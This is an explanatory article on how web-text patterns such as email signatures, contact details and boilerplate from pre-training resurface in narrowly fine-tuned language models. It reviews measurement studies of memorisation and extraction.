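# Pre-training artefacts in narrowly fine-tuned language models: how email signatures and other web patterns appear in domain-specific text

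## How a language model is pre-trained on web text and then fine-tuned

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, the first and much longer stage, they train the model on a very large and mixed body of text, mostly from the web. The result is called the base model. In fine-tuning, the same developers or others train the base model further on a smaller body of text (a corpus) chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning is narrow when the corpus has one subject, format or style, as when it contains only poems or only patents.

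Text typical of the web sometimes appears in the output of a narrowly fine-tuned model. In a hypothetical example, a hospital removes every name and contact detail from 20,000 clinical notes and fine-tunes a model on them. When a doctor asks for a new note, the model writes a reasonable one about a patient with chest pain, ending with a plan for follow-up. It then adds four more lines containing a person's name, the job title "Senior Communications Officer", a phone number and an email address. None of the notes contained anything like these lines, so they probably came from pre-training.

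### Tokens, prediction and loss

A model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines a token as the unit a model's tokenizer works with, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a byte-level fragment. The vocabulary is fixed and typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is often a single token, while an email address takes several. Because the vocabulary includes single characters, a model can spell out an address that does not appear in its training text.

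Given the tokens so far (the context), the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those scores, so that real text gets a higher probability. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

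$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss on a small batch of text, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$, called perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

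The formula gives every token the same weight, so a digit of a phone number in a page footer counts as much as a word of the article above it. It also does not measure whether the text is true. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that a high probability marks a sequence as typical, and that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A made-up phone number can therefore be a very probable continuation if it looks like a phone number and appears where phone numbers usually do.

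### What web text contains

Most pre-training text comes from web crawls, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These pages contain many registers, which are varieties of language tied to a situation of use. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorts web writing into register classes that include discussion forums, advertisements, news and song lyrics. The pages also contain boilerplate, the standard text that repeats across pages, such as contact blocks, lists of links, newsletter sign-ups and copyright lines.

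Web corpora contain a great deal of contact information and boilerplate. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for strings shaped like email addresses and phone numbers, checked samples of the matches by hand and estimated totals. They estimated that C4, a widely used corpus of 365 million web documents, contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. OpenWebText, a public imitation of the unreleased corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2 (released in 2019), has only 8 million documents. It contains an estimated 364,000 email addresses and 533,000 phone numbers, or one address for every 22 documents and one phone number for every 15. Elazar and colleagues also found that one of the most common ten-token strings in C4 is "You can follow any responses to this entry through", a line that blogging software prints under posts, and that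 the most frequent duplicate document in OSCAR, another web corpus, is a notice about registering before login, with 1.8 million copies.

Corpus builders try to remove this material. They first use a program called an extractor to separate the main text of a page from its HTML code. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three popular extractors, all of which rely on hand-written rules. One of them, jusText, cuts the page into blocks and judges each block by its length, its density of links and its share of very common words. An author's sign-off in full sentences looks much like the rest of the article by those measures. The choice of extractor also strongly affects which pages get into the corpus. When Li and colleagues ran the output of all three through the same later filters, only 39% of the pages that passed did so under more than one extractor.

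The filters that come next mostly keep or drop whole pages. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *ReScraper* that a page with one noisy paragraph therefore either loses its useful content or keeps its noise. One of their examples is a blog post about house prices in Moncton. The site's menus and copyright notices are on separate lines, so they are easy to remove. But the article's last paragraph ends with "Feel free to email me with your comments or questions", and only a tool that edits within a line can remove that sentence and keep the rest. Yu and colleagues trained a small language model to make such edits.

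Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, measured what ordinary filters leave behind in FineWeb, a large web corpus that its makers had already cleaned. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 20,000 documents line by line. Of the 328,472 lines, 86% were labelled clean. Contact and identification details made up 1.19% (3,898 lines, or about one for every five documents), promotional text and spam 2.23%, navigation 1.01%, and legal and administrative text 0.91%. Two human annotators agreed with the labels reasonably well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

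FineWeb's makers also anonymise email addresses, though names and phone numbers may remain, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). That report describes a model whose training data include corpora from the same pipeline. Some newer pipelines drop most of the hand-written rules. The pipeline in *AICC* (2025) uses a model with 0.6 billion weights to label each block of a page as main content or boilerplate. A model pre-trained on such data has probably seen less boilerplate per page than GPT-2 did.

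GPT-2 reproduced web patterns even without fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) includes several of GPT-2's continuations of a news story about stranded whales. One is interrupted by "Find more at" and a link. Another contains a photo credit, "Image copyright", followed by a name.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and trains the model on different text. It usually uses the same loss as pre-training and adjusts the weights step by step in the same way.

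Gwern Branwen's 2019 tutorial *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* documents a typical case. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, could continue a poem but easily slipped into prose, especially when given only an opening line. Branwen fine-tuned it on about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. This corpus was 117 megabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for GPT-2's pre-training corpus. After an hour or two of training, the average loss was 3.62, a perplexity of about 37. Much more training, with smaller adjustments at each step, lowered the loss to about 1.95, a perplexity of 7, and the model then wrote verse, some of it rhymed. The fine-tuning corpus still contained prose prefaces and annotations from the books, so prose in the output did not necessarily come from pre-training.

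Branwen's program updated all the weights of the model, which is full fine-tuning. For large models this needs a lot of memory, and many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. A model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, for example 8 or 16 in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025), and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that scales the addition. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, the number of trainable weights for that matrix falls from 16.8 million to 65,536. In its inventors' experiments on GPT-3, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning with 10,000 times fewer trainable weights, according to the summary in *Task Format as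 a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), although it often did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning in later comparisons on other models.

LoRA leaves the pre-trained matrices unchanged, so removing what it adds restores the base model. Full fine-tuning changes the matrices themselves, but it does not necessarily erase the base model, because it starts from the same weights and may not move them far. In work on instruction tuning that *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews, LoRA shifted the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. But the comparison depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. In the experiments of *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learned less and forgot less.

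### Sampling and stopping

A trained model generates text one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks one and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) tends to produce flat, repetitive text. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities in one or more ways, then pick a token at random in proportion to the adjusted probabilities.

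Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every score before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Holtzman and colleagues objected to using the same $k$ in every context. When one word is nearly certain, a $k$ of 40 keeps 39 poor candidates, and when hundreds of words would fit, it excludes most of them. They introduced top-p sampling, under the name nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with the context.

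Suppose the hospital's model has just finished writing the follow-up plan and, to keep the arithmetic short, only four tokens could come next. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 1 with top-k 3 or top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end-of-text | 70% | 93.1% | 55.6% | 72.9% |
| "Follow" | 15% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 15.6% |
| "Plan" | 11% | 2.3% | 16.2% | 11.5% |
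| "Contact" | 4% | 0.3% | 8.3% | 0% |

If "Contact" opens a signature block, one note in 25 would get such a block at temperature 1, and about one in 330 at temperature 0.5. Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes "Contact" because the other three tokens already cover 96% of the probability, but a threshold of 0.97 would include it.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is large enough to matter. In Aboulalaâ's example, implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. A 500-token text sampled without excluding them is almost certain to include at least one, and the model then continues from it.

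Sampling has no standard settings. For the machine-written texts in *MAGA-Bench* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ran at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9, Google's Gemma 3 12B at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 64, and several other models at temperature 1 with no truncation. The choice also depends on the kind of text. Branwen found that 0.7, then the usual temperature for GPT-2 prose, produced too many repeated lines in poetry. He settled on 0.9 to 1.

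The model can end a text itself by producing the end-of-text token, shown in the first row of the table. This token is an ordinary vocabulary entry, number 100,257 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), and has some probability at every step. Generation stops when the program draws this token or when the text reaches a length limit, which Holtzman and colleagues set at 200 tokens.

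Where the model places this token depends on how developers lay out the training text. In the usual GPT-style layout, which *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) follows, they put an end-of-text token after each document, join all the documents into one long stream and cut it into pieces of equal length, regardless of where documents end. One piece may hold the end of a recipe, an end-of-text token and the start of a football report. As *Screening Is Enough* (2026) notes, the model then also learns to predict the first token of the unrelated document that follows the end-of-text token, unless the developers leave that position out of the loss. The training method in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does leave it out, and also restricts each token's context to its own document.

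A small technical choice can keep the model from learning the end-of-text token during fine-tuning. Training programs often pad short examples to a common length and exclude the padding from the loss. If the end-of-text token is also used as padding, the program excludes the real endings too, and *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) warns that the fine-tuning examples then never teach the model when to stop.

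## What counts as a pre-training artefact

A passage in a fine-tuned model's output is a pre-training artefact if it meets three conditions. First, the fine-tuning corpus contains neither the passage nor others of its kind. Second, the base model, given similar text to continue, also produces such passages or gives them a substantial probability. Third, the prompt does not supply the passage. The contact block in the hospital example meets all three. Other unwelcome passages in a generated note fail at least one.

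| Passage in the generated note | Foreign to the fine-tuning notes? | Favoured by the base model? | Missing from the prompt? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A communications officer's name, phone number and email address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pre-training artefact |
| Three sentences from one patient's real note | No | No | Yes | Leak of fine-tuning data |
| A blood pressure that nobody measured | No | Yes | Yes | Invented fact |
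| The doctor's email address, which the doctor typed into the request | Yes | Yes | No | Copy from the prompt |
| A run of broken characters, sampled at a high temperature | Yes | No | Yes | Sampling error |

### What each condition excludes

Pre-training influences nearly everything a fine-tuned model writes, including its grammar and stock medical phrases. These don't count as artefacts only because an artefact must be foreign to the fine-tuning corpus. The same requirement excludes leaks of the fine-tuning data, which are easy to confuse with artefacts when the corpus is public. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, point out that the personal details in a public corpus may already have appeared in the pre-training data. A fine-tuned model that outputs them could have learned them at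 either stage.

Furukawa and Oprea therefore put synthetic details into medical and legal conversations, fine-tuned models on those conversations, and tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. Pre-training still interfered, because a model can give common dates and cities a high probability whoever the person is. They corrected for this by comparing each candidate's likelihood after a prompt about the person with its likelihood after a general prompt, such as "The date of birth is".

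Output that matches the fine-tuning data did not necessarily leak from it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the pre-trained model also completed some personal details that appear in the fine-tuning data, and that on one dataset it did better as the prompt grew to 100 tokens. A recurring pattern that looks like it came from the web can instead come from fine-tuning data, as the invented persona "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" did.

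The definition mentions the base model to exclude stray passages that fine-tuning or sampling introduced. Running the base model on the same notes helps to identify them. Suppose that the fine-tuned model adds a contact block to one note in 25. If the base model does so in one note in ten, fine-tuning has reduced an existing tendency without removing it. If the base model does so in none of a thousand notes, the fine-tuning files probably still contain some signatures, and the hospital should search them again.

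Copying from the prompt can be obvious or subtle. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the obvious case: a chatbot told to repeat the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel will do so whether or not it has memorised the book. A prompt can also give away most of an answer without containing it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured this as the overlap between a prompt $p$ and a target string $s$:

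$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest substring that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

The overlap calculation ignores capitals and punctuation. For an email address, it treats the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two results, weighted by length. For example, the prompt "name: Maria Keller, email:" might be followed by a Gmail address that consists of her two names. The prompt contains all 11 letters of the names and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is (11 + 4)/16, or 0.94, so a model could guess this address without having seen it.

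Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on names, addresses and phone numbers from the models' own pre-training corpus, in 32 languages. For each address, they gave the models the 100 tokens before it. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 527 addresses correctly, or 1.08%. The average overlap between prompt and address was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for the ones it missed. When the overlap was below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. For many of the phone numbers the model completed, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number.

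### Memorised strings and learned formats

An artefact can be a memorised string, such as a real person's email address, or a learned format that the model fills with invented content. Only a memorised string exposes someone's details from the training data, so the difference matters for privacy. It also matters when searching for evidence, because an invented signature won't appear in any corpus.

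The best-known evidence for memorised strings comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 without fine-tuning. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each with the largest version, which has 1.5 billion weights. They prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page for a third of the samples and used no prompt for the rest. They then ranked the samples by six measures, four of which favour text that is much more predictable under GPT-2 than by another standard, such as a smaller GPT-2 or a file-compression program. The researchers inspected 1,800 high-ranking samples by hand, searched for them on the web, and had GPT-2's developers check them against the training data. They found verbatim training text in 604 of them.

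These 604 examples included 54 licences, terms of use or copyright notices, 50 working web addresses, 45 pieces of promotional text and 32 sets of contact details, half of them for businesses. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a summary by four of the same researchers, reports that about 13% of the memorised examples contained names or contact details. That is about 80 examples, or one for every 7,600 samples GPT-2 generated. The true rate was probably higher, since the researchers read only 1,800 of the samples.

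One example closely resembles the artefact in the hospital's note. Given a short piece of web text, GPT-2 produced a man's name, work address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. Wallace and colleagues found his details on only six web pages.

Such recall depends heavily on the preceding text. Carlini and colleagues extracted 273 memorised examples by starting from web text, but could not reliably reproduce any of them from the same short opening. When they supplied all the text before the memorised passage, the model reproduced nearly all of them. A clinical note is unlikely to lead into a particular person's contact page, so the signature in the hospital example is more likely to be invented, using a format the model learned.

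In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) distinguished two ways a model can recall an email address. They called it "memorisation" when the model produces the address after being given the text that preceded it in training, and "association" when it produces the address from the owner's name. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They left out Enron's own addresses, which follow an obvious pattern, and kept 3,238 pairs of names and addresses.

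Given the 200 tokens before an address, the largest model (2.7 billion weights) recovered 285 addresses, or 8.80%. Given 50 tokens, it recovered 5.47%. With three simple prompts containing only the owner's name, it recovered one address at most. With a fourth prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email, it recovered 40, or 1.24%. The models had memorised addresses but linked them poorly to their owners.

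Even the 8.80% includes some guesses. Of the 285 addresses, 243 followed a standard pattern, such as first name and last name joined by a dot. To measure how often guessing works, Huang and colleagues tried the forwarded-email prompt on as many addresses as in the main test, but used ones that were not in the training data. The model got about six of these right (0.19%), compared with 40 in the main test. It therefore probably got most of the 40 right because it had been trained on them, though the comparison cannot show which ones.

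Luo and colleagues found no such gap. On 16,826 held-out examples whose addresses did not appear in the training data, their models succeeded about as often as on training examples with the same overlap. About 80% of the addresses the models recovered from names were Gmail addresses, typically with the owner's name before the @ sign. The two results are compatible because the forwarded-email prompt reproduced a layout from the training data, while prompts that give only a name mostly test whether the model can guess a naming convention.

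The same study also prompted the models for lists of email addresses without naming anyone. Only 0.29% of the addresses from the largest model and 0.34% of those from a smaller model in the same family were real. The output also included generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service". Almost all the addresses followed a learned format but had invented content.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, report the opposite proportion for gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. They found a prompt that made the model stop writing in its chat style and produce web-like text, often copied from its training data. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real personal data. An address is much more likely to be real when the model has also copied the text around it, so it is worth checking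 that text as well as the address.

Exact reproduction does not always mean that a model stored the particular string. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied sequences of which Pythia, a family of open models, could produce 32 tokens exactly when given the 32 before them. They sorted these sequences into three groups:

- Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data. In ordinary language these were largely web boilerplate, religious texts and software licences.
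- Reconstruction covers predictable sequences, such as a list of chapter numbers. A model can complete one of these without having seen it.
- Recollection covers the rest, which the model saw only a few times. Its share grew from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, which has 12 billion weights.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorised sequences at every model size. A newsletter notice or copyright line in a fine-tuned model's output is therefore likely to be a memorised string, since the web contains many identical copies. A personal signature is more likely to be a reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues did not measure that case, because they included only sequences from the training data, and the only predictable patterns they tested for were repetition and counting.

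### Evidence for short strings

Researchers usually accept a verbatim match as evidence of memorisation only if it is at least 50 tokens long. Cooper calls this the field standard and puts it at roughly 37 English words. Nasr and colleagues based the number on a comparison between a large training corpus and news articles written after the corpus was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive text, such as long runs of spaces or lists of numbers, which can match at any length.

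An email address is far too short to meet this standard. Luo and colleagues gave their models only 15 tokens to produce an email address or phone number. A complete contact block might reach 50 tokens, but a name and an email address would not. Applying the standard strictly would therefore miss most memorised contact details, but dropping it would count many lucky guesses as memorised, so short strings need other evidence of memorisation.

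One kind of evidence that a string comes from pre-training is how hard it is to guess. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings of 10 to 87 characters that GPT-2 reproduced, each from a single training document. Chance cannot plausibly explain such matches, even at 10 characters. A matching phone number is weaker evidence. If all of the estimated 19.7 million phone numbers in the C4 corpus were different ten-digit numbers, a random ten-digit number would match one of them about once in 500 tries. An email address that combines a common name with a popular provider is weaker still. Combined details are much stronger evidence, because guessing cannot reasonably explain a generated name, street address, phone number and fax number that all belong to the same person.

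Comparison with the base model answers a different question. It can show that a passage was already probable before fine-tuning, but a real address and an invented one may look the same by that measure. To tell them apart, researchers can compare a model that saw the string with one that did not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns this idea into a definition. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $S$ and $S'$ random subsets of the training data, and $M$ a measure of how well a model predicts the example $x$. Then

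$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'), x)]$$

In practice, researchers train many models on different subsets, sort them by whether the subset contained $x$, and subtract one group's average from the other's. Suppose models trained on an address complete it 60% of the time and the others 55%. Training on the address then adds only five percentage points, and the models could mostly predict it from the format and the prompt.

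This is the best available test for a short string because it needs no minimum length, but it takes a lot of compute. *TRAP* (2026) reduces the work to training two models in the same way on complementary halves of the data. The estimate is correct on average, but noisy when it comes from a single pair. If the string came from pre-training, most people who fine-tune a large model can't afford even two training runs. They can instead use a set of control strings, like the unseen addresses that Huang and colleagues used, which takes less compute. This gives the rate of lucky guesses for a whole group, but can't show whether any single string was a lucky guess.

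### Hard cases

A well-formed address that does not exist is still an artefact. The base model learned from the web that such addresses follow a name and a job title, the clinical notes contain none, and the doctor did not ask for one. The address is also invented, so the same words can be both an artefact and an invented fact. The unmeasured blood pressure in the table is only an invented fact, because clinical notes are full of blood pressures. A definition that required real addresses would exclude nearly all of those that Luo and colleagues obtained by asking for lists.

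Text is harder to classify when a model reproduces it even though its developers removed it from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They collected 50-token sequences that a model completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted these sequences from the data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. When the researchers instead deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new models completed about 1%.

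Near-copies and predictable patterns explain the results. For every surviving sequence they looked up in the original training data, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates that had escaped the filter. The survivors included a list of months, a table of bulk discounts and the copyright line of an online dictionary. If a fine-tuned model added that copyright line to a poem, the line would be an artefact, because the base model learned it from web pages. It is less clear whether the line would count as a memorised string, since the exact sequence was no longer in the data. Verbatim output of 50 tokens is strong evidence that the training data contained something very similar, but not that it contained that exact text.

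The same paper also shows that an exact-match search can miss the source of a passage in the fine-tuning corpus. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered copies of a recent text, for example by replacing some tokens with random ones or flipping the case of letters at random. In many of these set-ups, the model could reproduce the original text even though a search for matching token sequences would have found no copy in the fine-tuning data. A careful check that a passage is foreign to the corpus therefore has to look for near-copies and other examples of the same format, as well as the exact string.

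In the third case, web-like text came from the fine-tuning data, so it does not count as a pre-training artefact. *Sidequest*, a blog post inspired by Branwen's poetry tutorial, describes a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write haiku. Many of the model's verses sound like forum posts. One complains that something has been "posted a bunch", and another begins with "[deleted]", which Reddit displays in place of deleted comments. The fine-tuning corpus consisted of almost 250,000 mostly unintentional haiku that a program had found in Reddit comments. A reader who didn't know where the haiku came from would probably attribute the forum style to pre-training on the web.

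It is unclear where GPT-2 learned one remaining verse, a sentence from the "Litany against Fear" in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. At 16 words, it is well below the 50-token standard, but the match is clearly not a coincidence. GPT-2 may have learned it in pre-training. But the sentence divides into lines of five, seven and five syllables, so a program looking for accidental haiku would also have picked it up from a Reddit comment that quoted it. If the sentence is in the fine-tuning text, it is not an artefact. The blogger searched both the fine-tuning text and Google for several of the verses, but does not say which contained this one.

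## What has been measured in fine-tuned models

Researchers have used two kinds of test to look for pre-training text in fine-tuned models. In a free-writing test, they let the model write, then search its output for text from the web. In a completion test, they give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it can still produce the rest. The free-writing test is closer to the hospital's problem, because a doctor who asks for a clinical note does not supply the opening of a contact page. The two main free-writing studies, both from 2023, used GPT-2.

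### Web text in free writing

Borkar (2023), in *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?*, tested a public copy of GPT-2 large (774 million weights) that other researchers had fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This pairing makes it easier to tell pre-training text from fine-tuning text, because OpenAI left Wikipedia out of WebText, GPT-2's pre-training corpus. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that none of 1,000 random 20-token sequences from WebText appeared in WikiText-103. WikiText-103 also has recognisable typography, such as equals signs around headings.

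Borkar generated 2,000 samples of 256 tokens each, using top-k sampling ($k = 40$). Some samples started from a start-of-sequence token alone and others from ten random tokens of Common Crawl. Borkar ranked the samples by their perplexity under the original GPT-2, then searched the internet for their contents. The samples contained a phone number, links, a Twitter handle, 13-character tracking numbers, a snippet of code, a PubMed article number and a company number that led to staff details on a British government website. None of these items was in WikiText-103, but all were on the web.

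Some of these finds are better evidence of memorised strings than others. A model is very unlikely to guess a working 13-character tracking number. An eight-digit PubMed number is weaker evidence, because PubMed numbers its articles roughly in sequence and had more than 35 million by 2023, so more than a quarter of all eight-digit numbers lead to an article. Borkar also lists a pair of numbers as possible coordinates of a place in Nigeria, after cutting two digits from one and four from the other. Many pairs of numbers would point to some real place after such trimming. The model may have invented the PubMed numbers and coordinates by filling in a learned format.

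The samples with memorised web items opened with web text, which contained those items. They later switched to WikiText style, usually at a heading between equals signs.

The prompts may explain much of this. A prompt of ten Common Crawl tokens is web text, and language models are trained to continue text in kind. Borkar does not report how many samples began with each kind of prompt or which prompts preceded the finds. If every find followed a web prompt, the experiment shows only that the fine-tuned model could still continue web text, which is a much weaker result than producing it after a request for a Wikipedia article. Even the start token may make web text more likely, because it separated web documents throughout GPT-2's pre-training. That association may survive if the fine-tuning files did not also put the token before each article.

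The experiment also does not show how often such items appear, because Borkar does not count the ones found and the ranking deliberately put the samples most predictable to GPT-2 first. Borkar did not do a matching run with the original GPT-2, so the results cannot show whether fine-tuning had made such items rarer.

Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, counted instances of plagiarism in the output of fine-tuned models and compared the results with those for the pre-trained model. They fine-tuned three copies of the smallest GPT-2, one on 277,947 patent claims, one on 200,000 articles about COVID-19 and one on 250,000 abstracts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. Training took between 30,000 and 44,000 steps. The final losses on held-out text correspond to perplexities of about 6.5 for the patents, 15 for the COVID-19 articles and 17 for the abstracts.

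Each model then generated 10,000 texts with each of three sampling methods: temperature 1 without truncation, top-k and top-p. The prompt was always the end-of-text token alone, so it contained no web text. For the pre-trained model, Lee and colleagues used texts that OpenAI had already published, which were generated from the same token.

The researchers compared all of these texts with OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training corpus. For each generated text, a search engine retrieved the ten most similar documents, and a second program looked for matching passages in them. The researchers distinguished verbatim copies, paraphrases and copied ideas (passages that condense or expand a source's content). The table gives the number of texts per 10,000 that contained each kind of match with OpenWebText, for temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, in that order.

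| Model | Verbatim copies | Paraphrases | Copied ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained GPT-2 | 47, 65, 70 | 16, 32, 32 | 5, 38, 15 |
| Fine-tuned on patents | 0, 0, 0 | 36, 171, 94 | 21, 161, 130 |
| Fine-tuned on COVID-19 articles | 0, 0, 2 | 6, 79, 57 | 6, 122, 79 |
| Fine-tuned on arXiv abstracts | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |

Verbatim copying almost disappeared after fine-tuning. The pre-trained model copied a passage in 182 of 30,000 texts, or about one in 165. The three fine-tuned models together did so in two of 90,000.

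Lee and colleagues found that the pre-trained GPT-2 models copied some boilerplate, including a newsletter sign-up notice that asks readers to prove they are not robots and occurs up to 9,978 times in OpenWebText. They report the notice only for the pre-trained models. The fine-tuned models produced just two verbatim matches of any kind, so the notice must have become very rare in their output, at least in a form the method could detect.

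A match counted as verbatim only if it was at least 256 characters long, and the hospital's four-line signature has about 80 to 100. A fine-tuned model could therefore have added a real person's name, phone number and email address to every patent it wrote, and the verbatim count would still have been zero.

The search step may also miss longer passages in mixed-register output. The search engine compares the whole generated text with whole documents. If a long patent claim ends with a short newsletter notice, most of the query is about the invention, and the ten retrieved documents may not include the notice. Lee and colleagues found that their method detects 87% of verbatim copies, but they tested it on extracts that were copied in full.

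*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared ten terabytes of web text with answers to ordinary writing tasks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google chat models. Almost every answer contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters and about 0.01% one of 1,000. Almost all of the human-written texts in the study also contained 30-character matches, mostly because people use the same phrases. Lowering the minimum match length to that of a signature would therefore count common wording along with copied contact details. These were general chat models, so the percentages do not apply to narrowly fine-tuned ones.

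### Paraphrases and shared subject matter

Paraphrases of OpenWebText were more common in two of Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned models than in the pre-trained model. With top-k sampling, 1.71% of the patent model's texts contained such paraphrases, compared with 0.32% of the pre-trained model's. This could be read as evidence that fine-tuning makes pre-training text more frequent in a model's output.

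An example from the patent model suggests that a match with web text is not always a pre-training artefact. The model wrote a claim for a system with a "sense circuit", and the program matched it to a web page that quotes Apple's patent claim for a touch-sensitive device. The model was supposed to write patent claims, so the passage fits the fine-tuning corpus and is not an artefact. The web contains some patent language, and text from a model that writes only patent claims will resemble that language more often than text from a model that writes about everything.

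The counts for paraphrases and ideas are also less reliable than those for verbatim copies. On Lee and colleagues' test pairs, the program found 79% of the paraphrases but only 30% of the copied ideas. About 85% of the matches it labelled as paraphrases were correct. In a separate manual check of matches from GPT-2, only 62% of those labelled as copied ideas were correct.

Lee and colleagues suspected that similarity between the pre-training and fine-tuning corpora caused the paraphrases. To test this, they measured the perplexity of each fine-tuning corpus under the pre-trained GPT-2, as a rough indicator of how closely it resembled the pre-training data. The patents had the lowest perplexity, followed by the COVID-19 articles and then the abstracts. The patent model also produced the most paraphrases and copied ideas, and the abstract model the fewest.

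They then trained two new versions each of the patent and COVID-19 models. For one version of each, they removed the 30% of documents with the lowest perplexity. For the other, they chose documents without regard to perplexity. The paired versions had the same training settings, and each generated 5,000 texts per sampling method.

With top-k sampling, the number of texts with any kind of match fell from 218 to 133 for patents and from 173 to 92 for COVID-19. The reduction was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of model and sampling method. In the sixth, the COVID-19 model with plain temperature sampling, the number fell from 13 to 5, which could be due to chance.

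The test supports the explanation that similar corpora produce similar text. It is much weaker evidence about artefacts, because nearly all the matches were paraphrases or reused ideas. The patent model produced no verbatim copies before or after filtering. The COVID-19 model produced them only with top-p sampling, where filtering reduced the count from five to none. With so few verbatim copies to remove, the experiment cannot show whether filtering would remove a signature or a link. Lee and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so some of the difference may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

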